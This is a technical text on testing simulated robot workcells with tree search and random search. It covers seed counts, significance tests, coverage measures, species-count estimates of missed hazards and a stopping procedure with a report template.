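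Evenness can also be misleading. A search that finds three of the four hazards equally often and never finds the fourth scores 0.79, while one that finds all four, with 170, 10, 10 and 10 failures, scores only 0.42, although its user would learn about every flaw. Coverage should therefore come first. *SimFusion* reports both kinds of measure, with an average failure coverage of 94% and an average entropy (the sum in the evenness formula) of 0.45.

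Diversity scores that compare failures with each other are undefined for a run with fewer than two failures. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022), which compared test generators for driver-assistance systems, excluded a tool from the diversity comparison if more than 20% of its runs had too few failures to score. Coverage avoids this problem because a run without failures scores 0.

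A report of average coverage should also include a table showing which run found which hazard. If ten runs each find two of four hazards, average coverage is 50% whether they all found the same two or found all four between them. More restarts would probably help if different runs found different hazards, but do little if every run found the same two.

### The 2020 robot cell

In the 2020 trial, Huck and colleagues compared random search with the basic tree search, MCTS1, and with MCTS2, which commits to actions early. Each method had ten seeds per flaw and up to 200 episodes per run. The table gives the number of successful runs and, in brackets, the average number of episodes until the search found the hazard:

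| Planted flaw | Random search | MCTS1 | MCTS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed scanner field | 3 of 10 (166.8) | 10 of 10 (70.0) | 10 of 10 (49.7) |
| Protruding robot elbow | 3 of 10 (150.4) | 8 of 10 (63.3) | 9 of 10 (80.4) |
| Missing piece of fence | 8 of 10 (81.1) | 10 of 10 (34.9) | 10 of 10 (38.0) |

The averages make random search look faster than it was, because Huck and colleagues counted each unsuccessful run as 200 episodes. Random search doesn't learn, so every episode has the same chance of exposing the flaw. For the scanner field, the best estimate of that chance is 3 successes in 1,668 episodes, or one in 556. MCTS1 needed 70 episodes, so its advantage was closer to eightfold than to the factor of 2.4 implied by the averages in the table. An estimate from three successes is very rough, though.

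Leaving out the unsuccessful runs would be worse. For the protruding elbow, the three successful random searches took about 35 episodes on average and the eight successful MCTS1 runs took about 29, so the two methods would look almost equal.

Each model had only one flaw, so a run's coverage was either 0 or 100%. Random search found the elbow in 30% of runs and the fence in 80%, and the two share a start point. In a cell with both flaws, it would probably find both in about 24% of runs, provided that collisions at one flaw rarely end an episode that would have reached the other.

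The same calculation gives 80% for MCTS1, but it isn't valid for a tree search. Once the search has found the gap in the fence, its averages change and it may never go near the elbow. A trial with several flaws would have to measure whether that happens.

### The six workplaces of 2021

Each method again had ten seeds per workplace, this time with up to 320 episodes per run. The brackets show how many of the ten runs missed the hazard:

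| Planted flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Feed opening in a barrier is too close to the robot | 16.3 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
| Sensor mat is too narrow | 131.6 (1) | 203.4 (4) |
| Speed limit protects the arms and upper body but not the head | 83.1 (0) | 115.8 (1) |
| Robot sticks out towards a light curtain at one point on its path | 14.9 (0) | 28.5 (0) |
| Two robots stop only for their own scanner field | 69.4 (0) | 174.3 (2) |
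| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 (0) | 71.1 (0) |

The results table in Huck's thesis gives 12.8 instead of 16.3 for the feed opening. In the 2021 paper, 12.8 is the standard deviation for that workplace, so the thesis probably has a copying error.

If the two methods were equally reliable, a difference at least as large as one miss against seven would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

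Huck and colleagues write that tree search was significantly faster in all six workplaces. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages using their standard deviations, supports this for only two: the pair of robots and the heavy workpiece. Both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is approximate because a few slow runs dominate some averages and the limit of 320 episodes cuts other runs short.

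Tree search had the lower average in all six workplaces, which is more convincing than the result from any one of them. If each method were equally likely to have the lower average in a workplace, the same method would have it in all six only about 3% of the time.

As in 2020, each model had only one flaw, so the trial doesn't measure coverage of several.

### What ten seeds can establish

A method that succeeds in ten out of ten runs may still fail fairly often. If its true success rate were 69%, it would succeed ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for ten out of ten therefore runs from 69% to 100%. The interval is 44% to 97% for eight successes out of ten, and 7% to 65% for three.

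Fisher's exact test compares two such results directly. For the protruding elbow, MCTS1 succeeded eight times and random search three times, so 11 of the 20 runs succeeded. If the method made no difference, any 11 of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. The two-sided test adds up the chances of all splits at least as uneven as 8 against 3, in either direction:

$$p = \frac{2\,(5400 + 450 + 10)}{167960} \approx 0.07$$

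The three numbers in the brackets count the ways to get splits of 8–3, 9–2 and 10–1, and 167,960 counts the ways to choose 11 runs out of 20. The same test gives about 0.003 for the scanner field and 0.47 for the fence. Across all three flaws, MCTS1 succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and random search in 14 of 30, with a $p$ of about 0.0001. The trial is good evidence that tree search was more reliable than random search in this cell overall, but not for each flaw taken separately.

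Ten seeds per method are too few to detect even large differences reliably. If the true success rates were 80% and 30%, a trial with ten seeds would reach $p < 0.05$ only about 43% of the time, while one with 20 would do so roughly 80% of the time. Distinguishing 90% from 70% equally reliably would take about 70 seeds per method.

Coverage often needs fewer seeds than a yes-or-no result, because it also records partial success. The number of runs per method is roughly

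$$16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of coverage between runs and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If coverage typically varies by 25 percentage points, 16 runs per method are enough to detect a difference of 25 points, but a difference of 10 points takes 100. These numbers again give the trial an 80% chance of success.

Only whole runs count towards these numbers. The episodes within a run share a tree, so 200 failures from one run are not 200 independent observations.

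Comparing more methods requires more seeds for each. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* used five runs per tool. In several comparisons, every run of one tool was better than every run of the other, which gave a $p$ of 0.0079, the lowest possible with five runs each. Eight tools form 28 pairs, and a common correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0018, which no result from five runs per tool could meet.

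It also helps to use several models. Running 20 seeds in each of five robot cells gives a less precise result for any one cell than running all 100 seeds there, but it gives some idea of how much the result depends on the cell.

### A cheap first trial

A trial on a mathematical function with many dips takes seconds and can rule out a bad idea before a trial with a detailed robot simulation, which can take days. Moss (2021), who also led the flight-computer study, built such a function, called sierra, in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*.

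Sierra has two inputs, so it looks like a landscape seen from above. Its value at a point $x$ is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Each term $\mathcal{N}$ is a two-dimensional bell curve centred at $\mu_j$, with a width that depends on $\Sigma_j$. The minus sign turns the bells into dips. The middle dip is deeper than the rest. The user can change how narrow the dips are, how far apart the groups of dips are, and whether some dips are wider and shallower than others.

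A tester who wants to count the dips a search finds should first check how many exist. In Moss's formula, four pairs of bell curves share a centre, leaving 45 different centres, and neighbouring dips can merge into one.

Moss used the function to compare three versions of the cross-entropy method, with 50 seeds each, and did not try tree search. In one experiment, each version had 100 evaluations and started from a distribution centred on the deepest dip. The average final distance from that dip was 23.5 for the standard version, 12.2 for a version that also learned an approximation of the function, and 16.9 for a version that could follow several dips at once. Moss had expected the version that could follow several dips to do better when there were many competing dips. But the score measured only the distance to the deepest dip, so finding other dips did not improve it.

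A tester can adapt the function to tree search by, for example, placing it on a square 32 units wide and having each action select a quarter of the remaining square. Five actions narrow the search to one of 1,024 small squares, each one unit wide, and the reward is the depth at that square's centre. The tester also changes the score, counting a dip as found when the search reaches the small square that contains it. With 200 episodes, a random search would find any given dip about 18% of the time. If the adapted tree search does no better, it isn't worth trying on a robot.

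A search's success on sierra is weaker evidence than its failure, because the function lacks some of what makes hazards hard to find. Sierra slopes smoothly towards every dip, whereas a worker may have to walk away from the robot to reach a hazard. Sierra also has no safeguards, timing or accidents that cut an episode short.

### Fair baselines

An adapted tree search should compete with at least three others: random search, the unmodified tree, and the unmodified tree with restarts.

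The tester needs a complete log of the unmodified tree's episodes. Scoring only the single best sequence that the program by Lee and colleagues returns would limit the unmodified tree to one hazard per run, or 25% coverage in a model with four, even though its episodes may have exposed more. The unmodified tree also has to continue after its first failure if the adapted search does.

Restarts are the most important comparison for someone who wants to find several hazards, because they need no new algorithm. Both methods have to get the same total budget. If the adapted search gets one run of 1,000 episodes, the fair comparison is ten new trees with 100 episodes each, scored on all the hazards they find between them. Those ten trees count as one run, so a trial with 20 seeds needs 200 trees.

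Even random search needs a precise definition. For the workplaces with a fixed workflow, Huck listed all possible action sequences and drew from the list, so each was equally likely. Choosing a random action at each step gives different odds. Suppose a worker has two possible first actions, one leading to a single sequence and the other to 99. Drawing from the list picks the single sequence 1% of the time, compared with 50% when choosing step by step. If that sequence exposes a hazard, the choice of baseline could change the trial's result.

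Random search also shows whether the trial is too easy. In the flight-computer study, Moss and colleagues noticed that their methods found failures early and suggested that failures might be common in that simulation. If random search finds every planted hazard in the first tenth of the budget, the tester should make the hazards harder to reach before comparing search methods.

Changing one part of the search at a time makes the results easier to explain. *DreamTest* tests several ways of predicting failures, each with the same three search algorithms and the same simulation budget, so a difference in the results comes from the predictor and not from the algorithm. A tester who adds both a diversity bonus and wider progressive widening should likewise test each alone, because one of them may produce all of the improvement.

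### Trials with more than one hazard

The control-panel workplace experiment in Huck's thesis is close to the trial described here. One model contained two planted flaws, and Huck ran each search ten times. But Huck measured the number of unsafe action sequences and their average risk, not the number of flaws found, so a run could score well by finding many sequences that all exposed the same flaw. The tree search was also adapted, but only to keep the worker to possible sequences, not to encourage variety.

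Huck's logs record the action sequence, continuous values such as walking speed, and the highest risk for every unsafe simulation, which is enough to measure coverage afterwards. Replaying these episodes with one flaw repaired would show how many of the ten runs found both flaws.

The crosswalk study by Corso and colleagues tested a tree search adapted for variety, and its diversity bonus raised the number of failure types found from one to three. But nobody had planted these failures, so the total number of types was unknown. So neither study measures the share of planted hazards that an adapted tree search finds.

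### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A test on planted flaws is useful only if a search that finds them also finds real ones. Some of the flaws in the robot studies are plausible mistakes, such as a mat that is too narrow or a scanner field that is too small. Huck and colleagues restricted their method to mistakes in design, configuration and programming, and left out random faults such as a broken sensor. Their results therefore don't show how well a search would find hazards caused by random faults.

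The main objection is that people can plant only the flaws they think of. The elbow accident in the gearbox workplace came from an interaction that nobody had planned. Huck argues in the thesis that such hazards are typical of complex systems, because every part can work as specified while the combination is unsafe. A search may be poor at finding these interactions even if it is good at finding missing fence panels.

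Testers can plant some interactions on purpose. In the heavy-workpiece workplace, the speed limit is safe until the robot picks up its load. The accident can happen only if the worker reaches the robot after then. A flaw like this tests whether a search can find the right order of events as well as the right place.

A better source of realistic flaws is the system's own history. Engineers can put back mistakes they repaired in earlier versions. These flaws are real, though this method still favours the kinds that people or existing tests could find. People outside the project can add others, and a program can make random changes, such as moving the edge of a scanner field by a random distance. Many random changes will be harmless, so the tester has to check that each one allows an accident.

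Real systems can also fail in ways that need different risk metrics. The flight-computer study looked for turns with the wrong length. An appendix to Moss's thesis describes three other kinds of failure: kinks where a straight line meets a turn, gaps in the path, and errors in the course direction. Each has its own miss distance. If every planted flaw produced the same kind of collision, a trial would not test this difficulty, because one metric would guide the search to all of them.

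Which method performs better can depend on how hard the flaws are to find, as it did when Huck varied the light curtain's speed. A trial with only easy flaws or only hard ones could therefore favour either method. It is safer to plant flaws of varying difficulty and report the success rate for each separately.

The tester should also keep a separate list of failures that no planted flaw explains. These may be the most realistic hazards in the model, but they don't belong in the coverage score because its total is fixed before the trial. If two methods have equal coverage and only one finds such failures, that is a reason to prefer that method.

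## Estimating what was missed and deciding when to stop

In a real search, nobody knows how many hazards the system contains, so a tester can't calculate what share of them the search has found. The tester has to judge from the log whether more episodes are likely to reveal new hazards.

### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct hazards found against the number of episodes simulated. It rises quickly while the search finds the common hazards, then flattens. Suppose three hazards have a 5%, 1% and 0.1% chance of appearing in each random episode. On average, the search finds 1.7 of them in 100 episodes and 2.6 in 1,000. After 1,000 episodes, there is still a 37% chance that the rarest one is missing, even though the curve may have been flat for hundreds of episodes.

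With a tree search, a flat curve can also mean that the search has collapsed. If the curve reaches three hazards at episode 210 and stays there until episode 1,000, the cell may have only three hazards, or the search may have spent the last 790 episodes finding the same one repeatedly.

The time since the last discovery is also an unreliable guide. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, gives an example from fuzzing, which tests software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer AFL looked for new paths through the code of an image-processing library. After 12 hours, it had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had last found one 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about nine times rarer.

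### Testing a flat curve

To find out why a curve is flat, the tester can grow new trees from other start states or use part of the budget for random episodes. Random episodes ignore the tree's averages, so a collapse can't affect them.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A new hazard appears | The first search had collapsed or could not reach it | Continue with restarts and random episodes |
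| The known hazards appear in varying proportions | The search has found most of what it can reach | Estimate how many hazards remain |
| Every new tree ends on the same hazard | The reward strongly favours that hazard | Repair or block it, then test again |
| Random episodes cause no failures | Failures are too rare for random search | Rely on restarts instead |

If 300 random episodes expose nothing new, the chance that a random episode exposes a new hazard is below 1%, at 95% confidence, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. For a test without failures, Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require more than 18,000 episodes to support the same claim. The direct calculation is valid here, so 300 episodes are enough. But a hazard that requires eight precise steps could have a chance far below 1%, so random episodes would almost never expose it.

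Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan a similar comparison for fuzzers. They will start two searches from the same inputs, one that learns from its discoveries and one that doesn't. At each step $n$ they compare

$$\Gamma(n) = [S_G(n+1) - S_G(n)] - [S_B(n+1) - S_B(n)]$$

where $S_G$ and $S_B$ are the numbers of discoveries made with and without learning. A tester could add up this difference over batches of, say, 100 episodes for a tree search and a random search. It should be positive while the tree is finding hazards faster. If it turns negative, the random search is still making discoveries and the tree has fallen behind, which suggests a collapse. Their paper is a registered report, published before the experiments, so it has no results yet.

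### Two estimates from counting species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. They estimate this from the rare species in the sample, because the common ones carry almost no information about what is missing. Böhme proposed applying these methods to software testing, treating each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. In a hazard search, each failure can be treated as an insect and each hazard as a species.

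Suppose a search finds 40 failures, which the tester sorts into six groups of sizes 20, 9, 7, 2, 1 and 1. Let $n$ be the number of failures, $f_1$ the number of groups containing one failure and $f_2$ the number containing two. Here $n = 40$, $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new group is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{2}{40} = 5\%$$

To see why, pick one of the 40 failures at random and set it aside. The chance that its group is missing from the other 39 is 2 in 40, because only two groups have a single failure. The Good-Turing estimate applies the same chance to the next failure belonging to a new group.

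The second estimate, Chao1, gives the total number of groups:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $S$ is the number found so far. The factor $(n-1)/n$ is close to 1, and without it the result is $6 + 2^2/(2 \cdot 1) = 8$. If no group has been seen exactly twice, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ replaces the last fraction.

Chao1 is a lower estimate. If a failure exposes hazard $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected numbers of hazards seen zero times, once and twice are

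$$\sum_i (1-p_i)^n, \qquad \sum_i np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \sum_i \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the first sum is at least $(n-1)/n$ times the square of the second, divided by twice the third. The two sides of this inequality are equal only if all hazards are equally likely. If some are much rarer than the rest, the true total can be far above the estimate.

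With so few failures, both estimates are rough. Chao1 would rise from 8 to about 11.5 if the 41st failure belonged to a new group, and fall to about 6.3 if it belonged to one of the groups seen once. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is below $1/n$. With 40 failures, this guarantees only that the typical error is under 16 percentage points, three times the estimate.

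The 5% is also the chance that the next failure, not the next episode, exposes a new hazard. If the 40 failures came from 400 episodes, the chance per episode is about 2/400, or 0.5%, so finding the next new hazard would take about 200 episodes. Neither percentage is an accident rate for a real factory, because the search steers the simulated worker toward injury.

### When the search has found no failures

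If a search finds no failures, the tester can still use Good-Turing by counting situations instead. Böhme's fuzzer found no crash in a week, so he used paths through the program as species. A crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of finding a crash is no higher than the chance of finding any new behaviour. In a robot cell, a situation might be "worker behind the light curtain while the robot is lifting a part". If 1,000 random episodes each end in one situation and eight situations occur only once, the estimated chance that the next episode ends in a new situation or a first failure is at most 0.8%.

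Böhme's figures can also be used to check Chao1. By Chao1's estimate, AFL had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours and 97.9% after 24 hours. AFL had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, about 5,100 after 24 hours and 5,392 by the end of the week, so the true share was at most 92% at 12 hours and at most about 95% at 24 hours. The first estimate may have been too low. The second was too high, because it implied a total of about 5,200 paths, fewer than AFL went on to find.

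### Why a tree breaks both estimates

Both estimates require failures to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, meaning that the chance of each hazard stays the same from one failure to the next and no failure influences a later one. A tree search violates both conditions by design, because each reward changes where later episodes go.

Suppose the tree in the example collapses onto the most common hazard after 40 failures and finds it 360 more times. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 5% to 2/400, or 0.5%, although the tester has learned nothing about the other hazards. The Chao1 estimate stays at 8 because $f_1$ and $f_2$ haven't changed.

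A tree that exploits its discoveries well can also make the search look more complete than it is, because it leaves fewer groups seen only once. When an episode exposes a new hazard with a high reward, the search returns to it, and the new group soon has ten members instead of one. If this happens to every group, $f_1$ is zero, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missed probability is 0% and Chao1 adds nothing to the number of hazards already found.

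The 0% estimate may be correct for the tree's next episode, because a collapsed tree is unlikely to find anything new. But the tester wants to know whether the system has more hazards, and can't learn that from this estimate.

### What research on fuzzers can contribute

Many fuzzers adapt in a similar way. A greybox fuzzer keeps each input that reached new code as a "seed" and makes small changes to it, so its discoveries influence what it tries next. In 2018, Böhme expected the resulting bias to shrink as discoveries became rarer, and his first experiments with AFL supported this. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk of an undiscovered error, and that someone who uses them to decide when to stop might need to search orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level they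 wanted.

Böhme and colleagues explain that a fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns. When a tree collapses into repeating one hazard, its chance of finding any other hazard falls, so a correction for the bias in fuzzers may fail on it. Most of the following corrections have been tested only on software.

**Counting only recent discoveries.** The Reset estimate counts the species seen once since the fuzzer last added a seed. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested it on eight programs, and it was too low by at least two orders of magnitude on all of them. The printed formula divides recent discoveries by the number of inputs in the whole campaign, which may explain part of the error. In a tree search, a collapse also affects recent episodes most, so this correction is a poor choice.

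**Estimating each branch separately.** The Mean Local estimate is the average chance of a discovery across seeds, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. If a seed has been used $n_t$ times and no species has been seen exactly once from it, its estimated chance is $1/(n_t+2)$. In Lee and Böhme's tests, the Mean Local estimate was typically about 70 times too high, but an overestimate keeps the tester from stopping too early.

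A tester could apply this to the first actions of a tree. In the two-branch example, with 985 episodes on the right and 15 on the left, suppose no hazard has been seen exactly once on either side. The local chances are then 1/987 on the right and 1/17 on the left. Their average is 0.2% when weighted by visits, but 3% when weighted equally, because the left has so few episodes. Equal weighting is more useful for finding several hazards, although the episodes within each branch are still not independent.

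*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shuffles the results from recent stretches of a campaign and treats them as independent draws. It then extends the trend to predict how fast the fuzzer will make discoveries later. On four of five programs, its prediction errors were at least ten times smaller than those of a standard method. This approach could help predict how productive a search will remain while it is still finding different hazards. It can't detect that a search has started finding only one hazard, because shuffling 500 repeats of the same hazard changes nothing.

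**Waiting until $f_1$ equals $f_2$.** Some researchers propose that a fuzzer's bias becomes negligible once the number of species seen exactly once ($f_1$) equals the number seen exactly twice ($f_2$). Attanayake and colleagues are testing this idea and warn that the bias may level off or grow again. With only six groups of failures, $f_1$ and $f_2$ can easily be equal by chance.

### Counting runs instead of failures

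The best option for a tree search is to treat each whole run as one draw, because separate runs with the same settings are independent. Chao2, a version of Chao1 that Liyanage and colleagues use for fuzzers, needs only a record of which hazards each run found.

Suppose 20 runs find six hazards, which appear in 18, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the runs. Now $f_1 = 2$ is the number of hazards found in exactly one run, $f_2 = 1$ is the number found in exactly two, and the number of runs is $t = 20$. Chao2 gives

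$$6 + \frac{19}{20}\cdot\frac{2^2}{2 \cdot 1} = 7.9$$

It no longer matters if a run repeats a hazard 500 times, because that counts once.

The ratio $f_1/t = 0.1$ is roughly the number of new hazards to expect from one more run. The chance of finding at least one new hazard can be lower, because a single run can find several. To estimate that chance, Lee and Böhme recommend using the fraction of runs that found at least one hazard no other run found. If the same run found both rare hazards, that fraction is one in 20, or 5%. If different runs found them, it is 10%.

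This adjustment made a large difference in tests with a fuzzer that doesn't adapt. After 24 hours on one program, 425 pieces of code had been reached only once, but they fell into 59 clusters of pieces that had appeared together. When the fuzzer then ran an equal number of further inputs, 58 of those inputs reached new code. Across programs, the adjusted estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

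The tester can also estimate what more runs would bring. With $\hat{f}_0 = 1.9$ hazards estimated to be missing, the expected number of new hazards in $m$ more runs is

$$\hat{f}_0\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{f_1}{t\hat{f}_0 + f_1}\right)^m\right] = 1.9\,(1 - 0.95^m)$$

Ten more runs should find about 0.8 new hazards, and 20 more runs should find about 1.2. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size. Even short-range predictions can fail if the search adapts. For example, ten minutes into one AFL campaign, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code after 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%.

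Even independent runs can all end on the same hazard. If 20 of 20 runs find only that hazard, Chao2 estimates a total of one. Results from different start states also need separate estimates, unless the tester chose each run's start state at random.

A tester can check how far to trust the estimate by running the search on a model with planted hazards. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) mentions a similar application, in which each species is a mutant, a copy of a program with a deliberate error. The estimate is then the number of mutants the tests could ever detect. If a model of a robot cell has six planted hazards and Chao2 repeatedly gives about four, the tester knows that Chao2 underestimates the total for this kind of search.

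### Covering the space

A tester can also measure how much of the possible behaviour the search has tried. The simplest measure is the share of descriptor cells with at least one episode. Situation coverage is a similar measure that counts combinations of circumstances from a written list. For example, five worker positions, four phases of robot movement and two scanner states make 40 situations, so a search that reached 36 of them has covered 90%.

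Dispersion measures the largest untested gap. Suppose workers tried to reach through a 10-metre fence at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 metres from one end. The point furthest from any attempt is at 5.5 metres, and its distance to the nearest attempt, 2.5 metres, is the dispersion. Calculating dispersion shows where to test next, but a single gap determines the result, however well the search covered the rest.

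Corso and colleagues therefore also describe an average over a grid of $n$ points with spacing $\delta$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{n}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest attempt. With a grid point every metre, the fence is 45% covered. With one every two metres, it is 58% covered by the same five attempts, so a coverage figure means little without the grid.

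A third measure, star discrepancy, is the largest difference between a region's share of the episodes and its share of the space. If 985 of 1,000 episodes fall in the right half of the cell, the discrepancy is at least $0.985 - 0.5 = 0.485$. This measure is good for detecting a collapse because extra episodes in the same place don't lower it.

All these measures depend on which space they describe. Even a long search covers practically none of the possible action sequences in a robot cell. Physical states are easier to cover, but some are impossible, such as a worker standing inside a solid fence. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no general way to decide which code in a program is reachable, so a tester can't always know whether what remains uncovered is impossible or was merely missed. Corso and colleagues describe one response, which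 is to stop when coverage has almost stopped growing. For a tree search, this rule has the same weakness as the discovery curve, since a collapsed tree also adds no coverage.

A search can cover the whole space and still miss a hazard, because a hazard can occupy a tiny part of a cell. If 2% of the episodes in a situation expose it, one visit will probably miss it. The worker whose elbow pressed a start button was reaching for a part, a situation that almost any test of that workplace would count as covered. A search could also find every hazard while leaving most of the space unvisited, if the unvisited part is safe.

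Coverage is still a useful guide. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) compared ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covered and how many bugs it found. However, ranking the fuzzers by coverage often gave a different winner than ranking them by bugs found. Coverage therefore gives good reason to test an empty region, but only weak evidence that a well-covered region is safe.

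### What a search can claim

Safe episodes can prove that no worker can reach the moving robot only if they include every possible episode, whereas a single collision disproves it. At the speed of Huck's control-panel simulation, trying all 656 billion sequences of the 2020 cell would take about 75,000 years and would still leave out variations in walking speed and arm position.

Proving that no hazard was missed requires formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system to reason about every possible disturbance. Corso and colleagues note that this is often too difficult for large systems, which is why engineers turn to simulation. Even a proof would cover only the model. For example, if the simulated robot always brakes as specified, neither a proof nor a search can show that the real robot's brakes are worn.

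Böhme argues that a tester can estimate the chance that the next input exposes an error. He therefore disagrees with an older argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no amount of testing justifies any confidence that a program has no errors. But his estimate applies only to inputs that the same fuzzer could generate. A fuzzer could have a one-in-a-million chance of finding an error that another method would find immediately, just as a search of 1.6-second episodes will never find an accident that takes three seconds.

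Huck presents simulation-based search as a supplement to existing hazard analysis. A search that finds no hazards does not justify skipping the checklist.

### A stopping procedure

1. **Fix the rules first.** Set the total budget, the definition of a hazard, and a threshold such as 0.05 expected new hazards per run. Also decide when to check it. An estimate that fluctuates will eventually dip below any threshold by chance, so checking after every run makes stopping too early more likely.

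2. **Run new trees in batches of ten with the same settings.** After each batch, update the discovery curve and the estimates. If $f_1$ is zero, use one instead, as Lee and Böhme do, so that the estimate never reaches zero. A threshold of 0.05 then requires at least 20 runs.

3. **When two batches in a row find nothing new, test the flat curve.** Use random episodes and other start states. If they expose a new hazard, return to step 2.

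4. **Look at the empty regions.** Separate the impossible ones from those the search merely missed, and send some episodes to the latter.

5. **Repair or patch the most common hazard and run another batch.** This can expose hazards that it was hiding. These runs need their own estimate, because the system has changed.

6. **Stop when the estimate is at or below the threshold and steps 3 to 5 find nothing new, or when the budget runs out.** The report should state which of these happened.

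The threshold of 0.05 and the batches of ten are suggestions, and a tester with a slow simulator may have to accept a higher threshold.

### A report template

The example column continues the invented search with 20 runs:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and simulator | Cell layout version 3, two start states chosen at random for each run, no patches |
| Budget | 20 runs of 100 episodes, 300 random episodes, 100 episodes aimed at empty regions |
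| Definition of a hazard | Failures that need different repairs from the attached list |
| Discovery curve | Six hazards, first found in runs 1, 1, 2, 5, 9 and 16 |
| Restarts | Hazards found in 18, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of 20 runs |
| Repeats | 640 failures, of which 634 were repeats |
| Random episodes | Two known hazards, nothing new |
| Estimates | At least 7.9 hazards in total, about 0.1 new hazards expected in the next run |
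| Regions never visited | Four of 40 situations: two impossible, two not reached even with aimed episodes |
| Reason for stopping | Budget spent, threshold of 0.05 not met |

The tester should attach the full log and a plot of the discovery curve, so that someone else can sort the failures by a different rule. The summary of this example should give the number of hazards found, the estimate that at least two more remain, and the two situations that nobody has tested.
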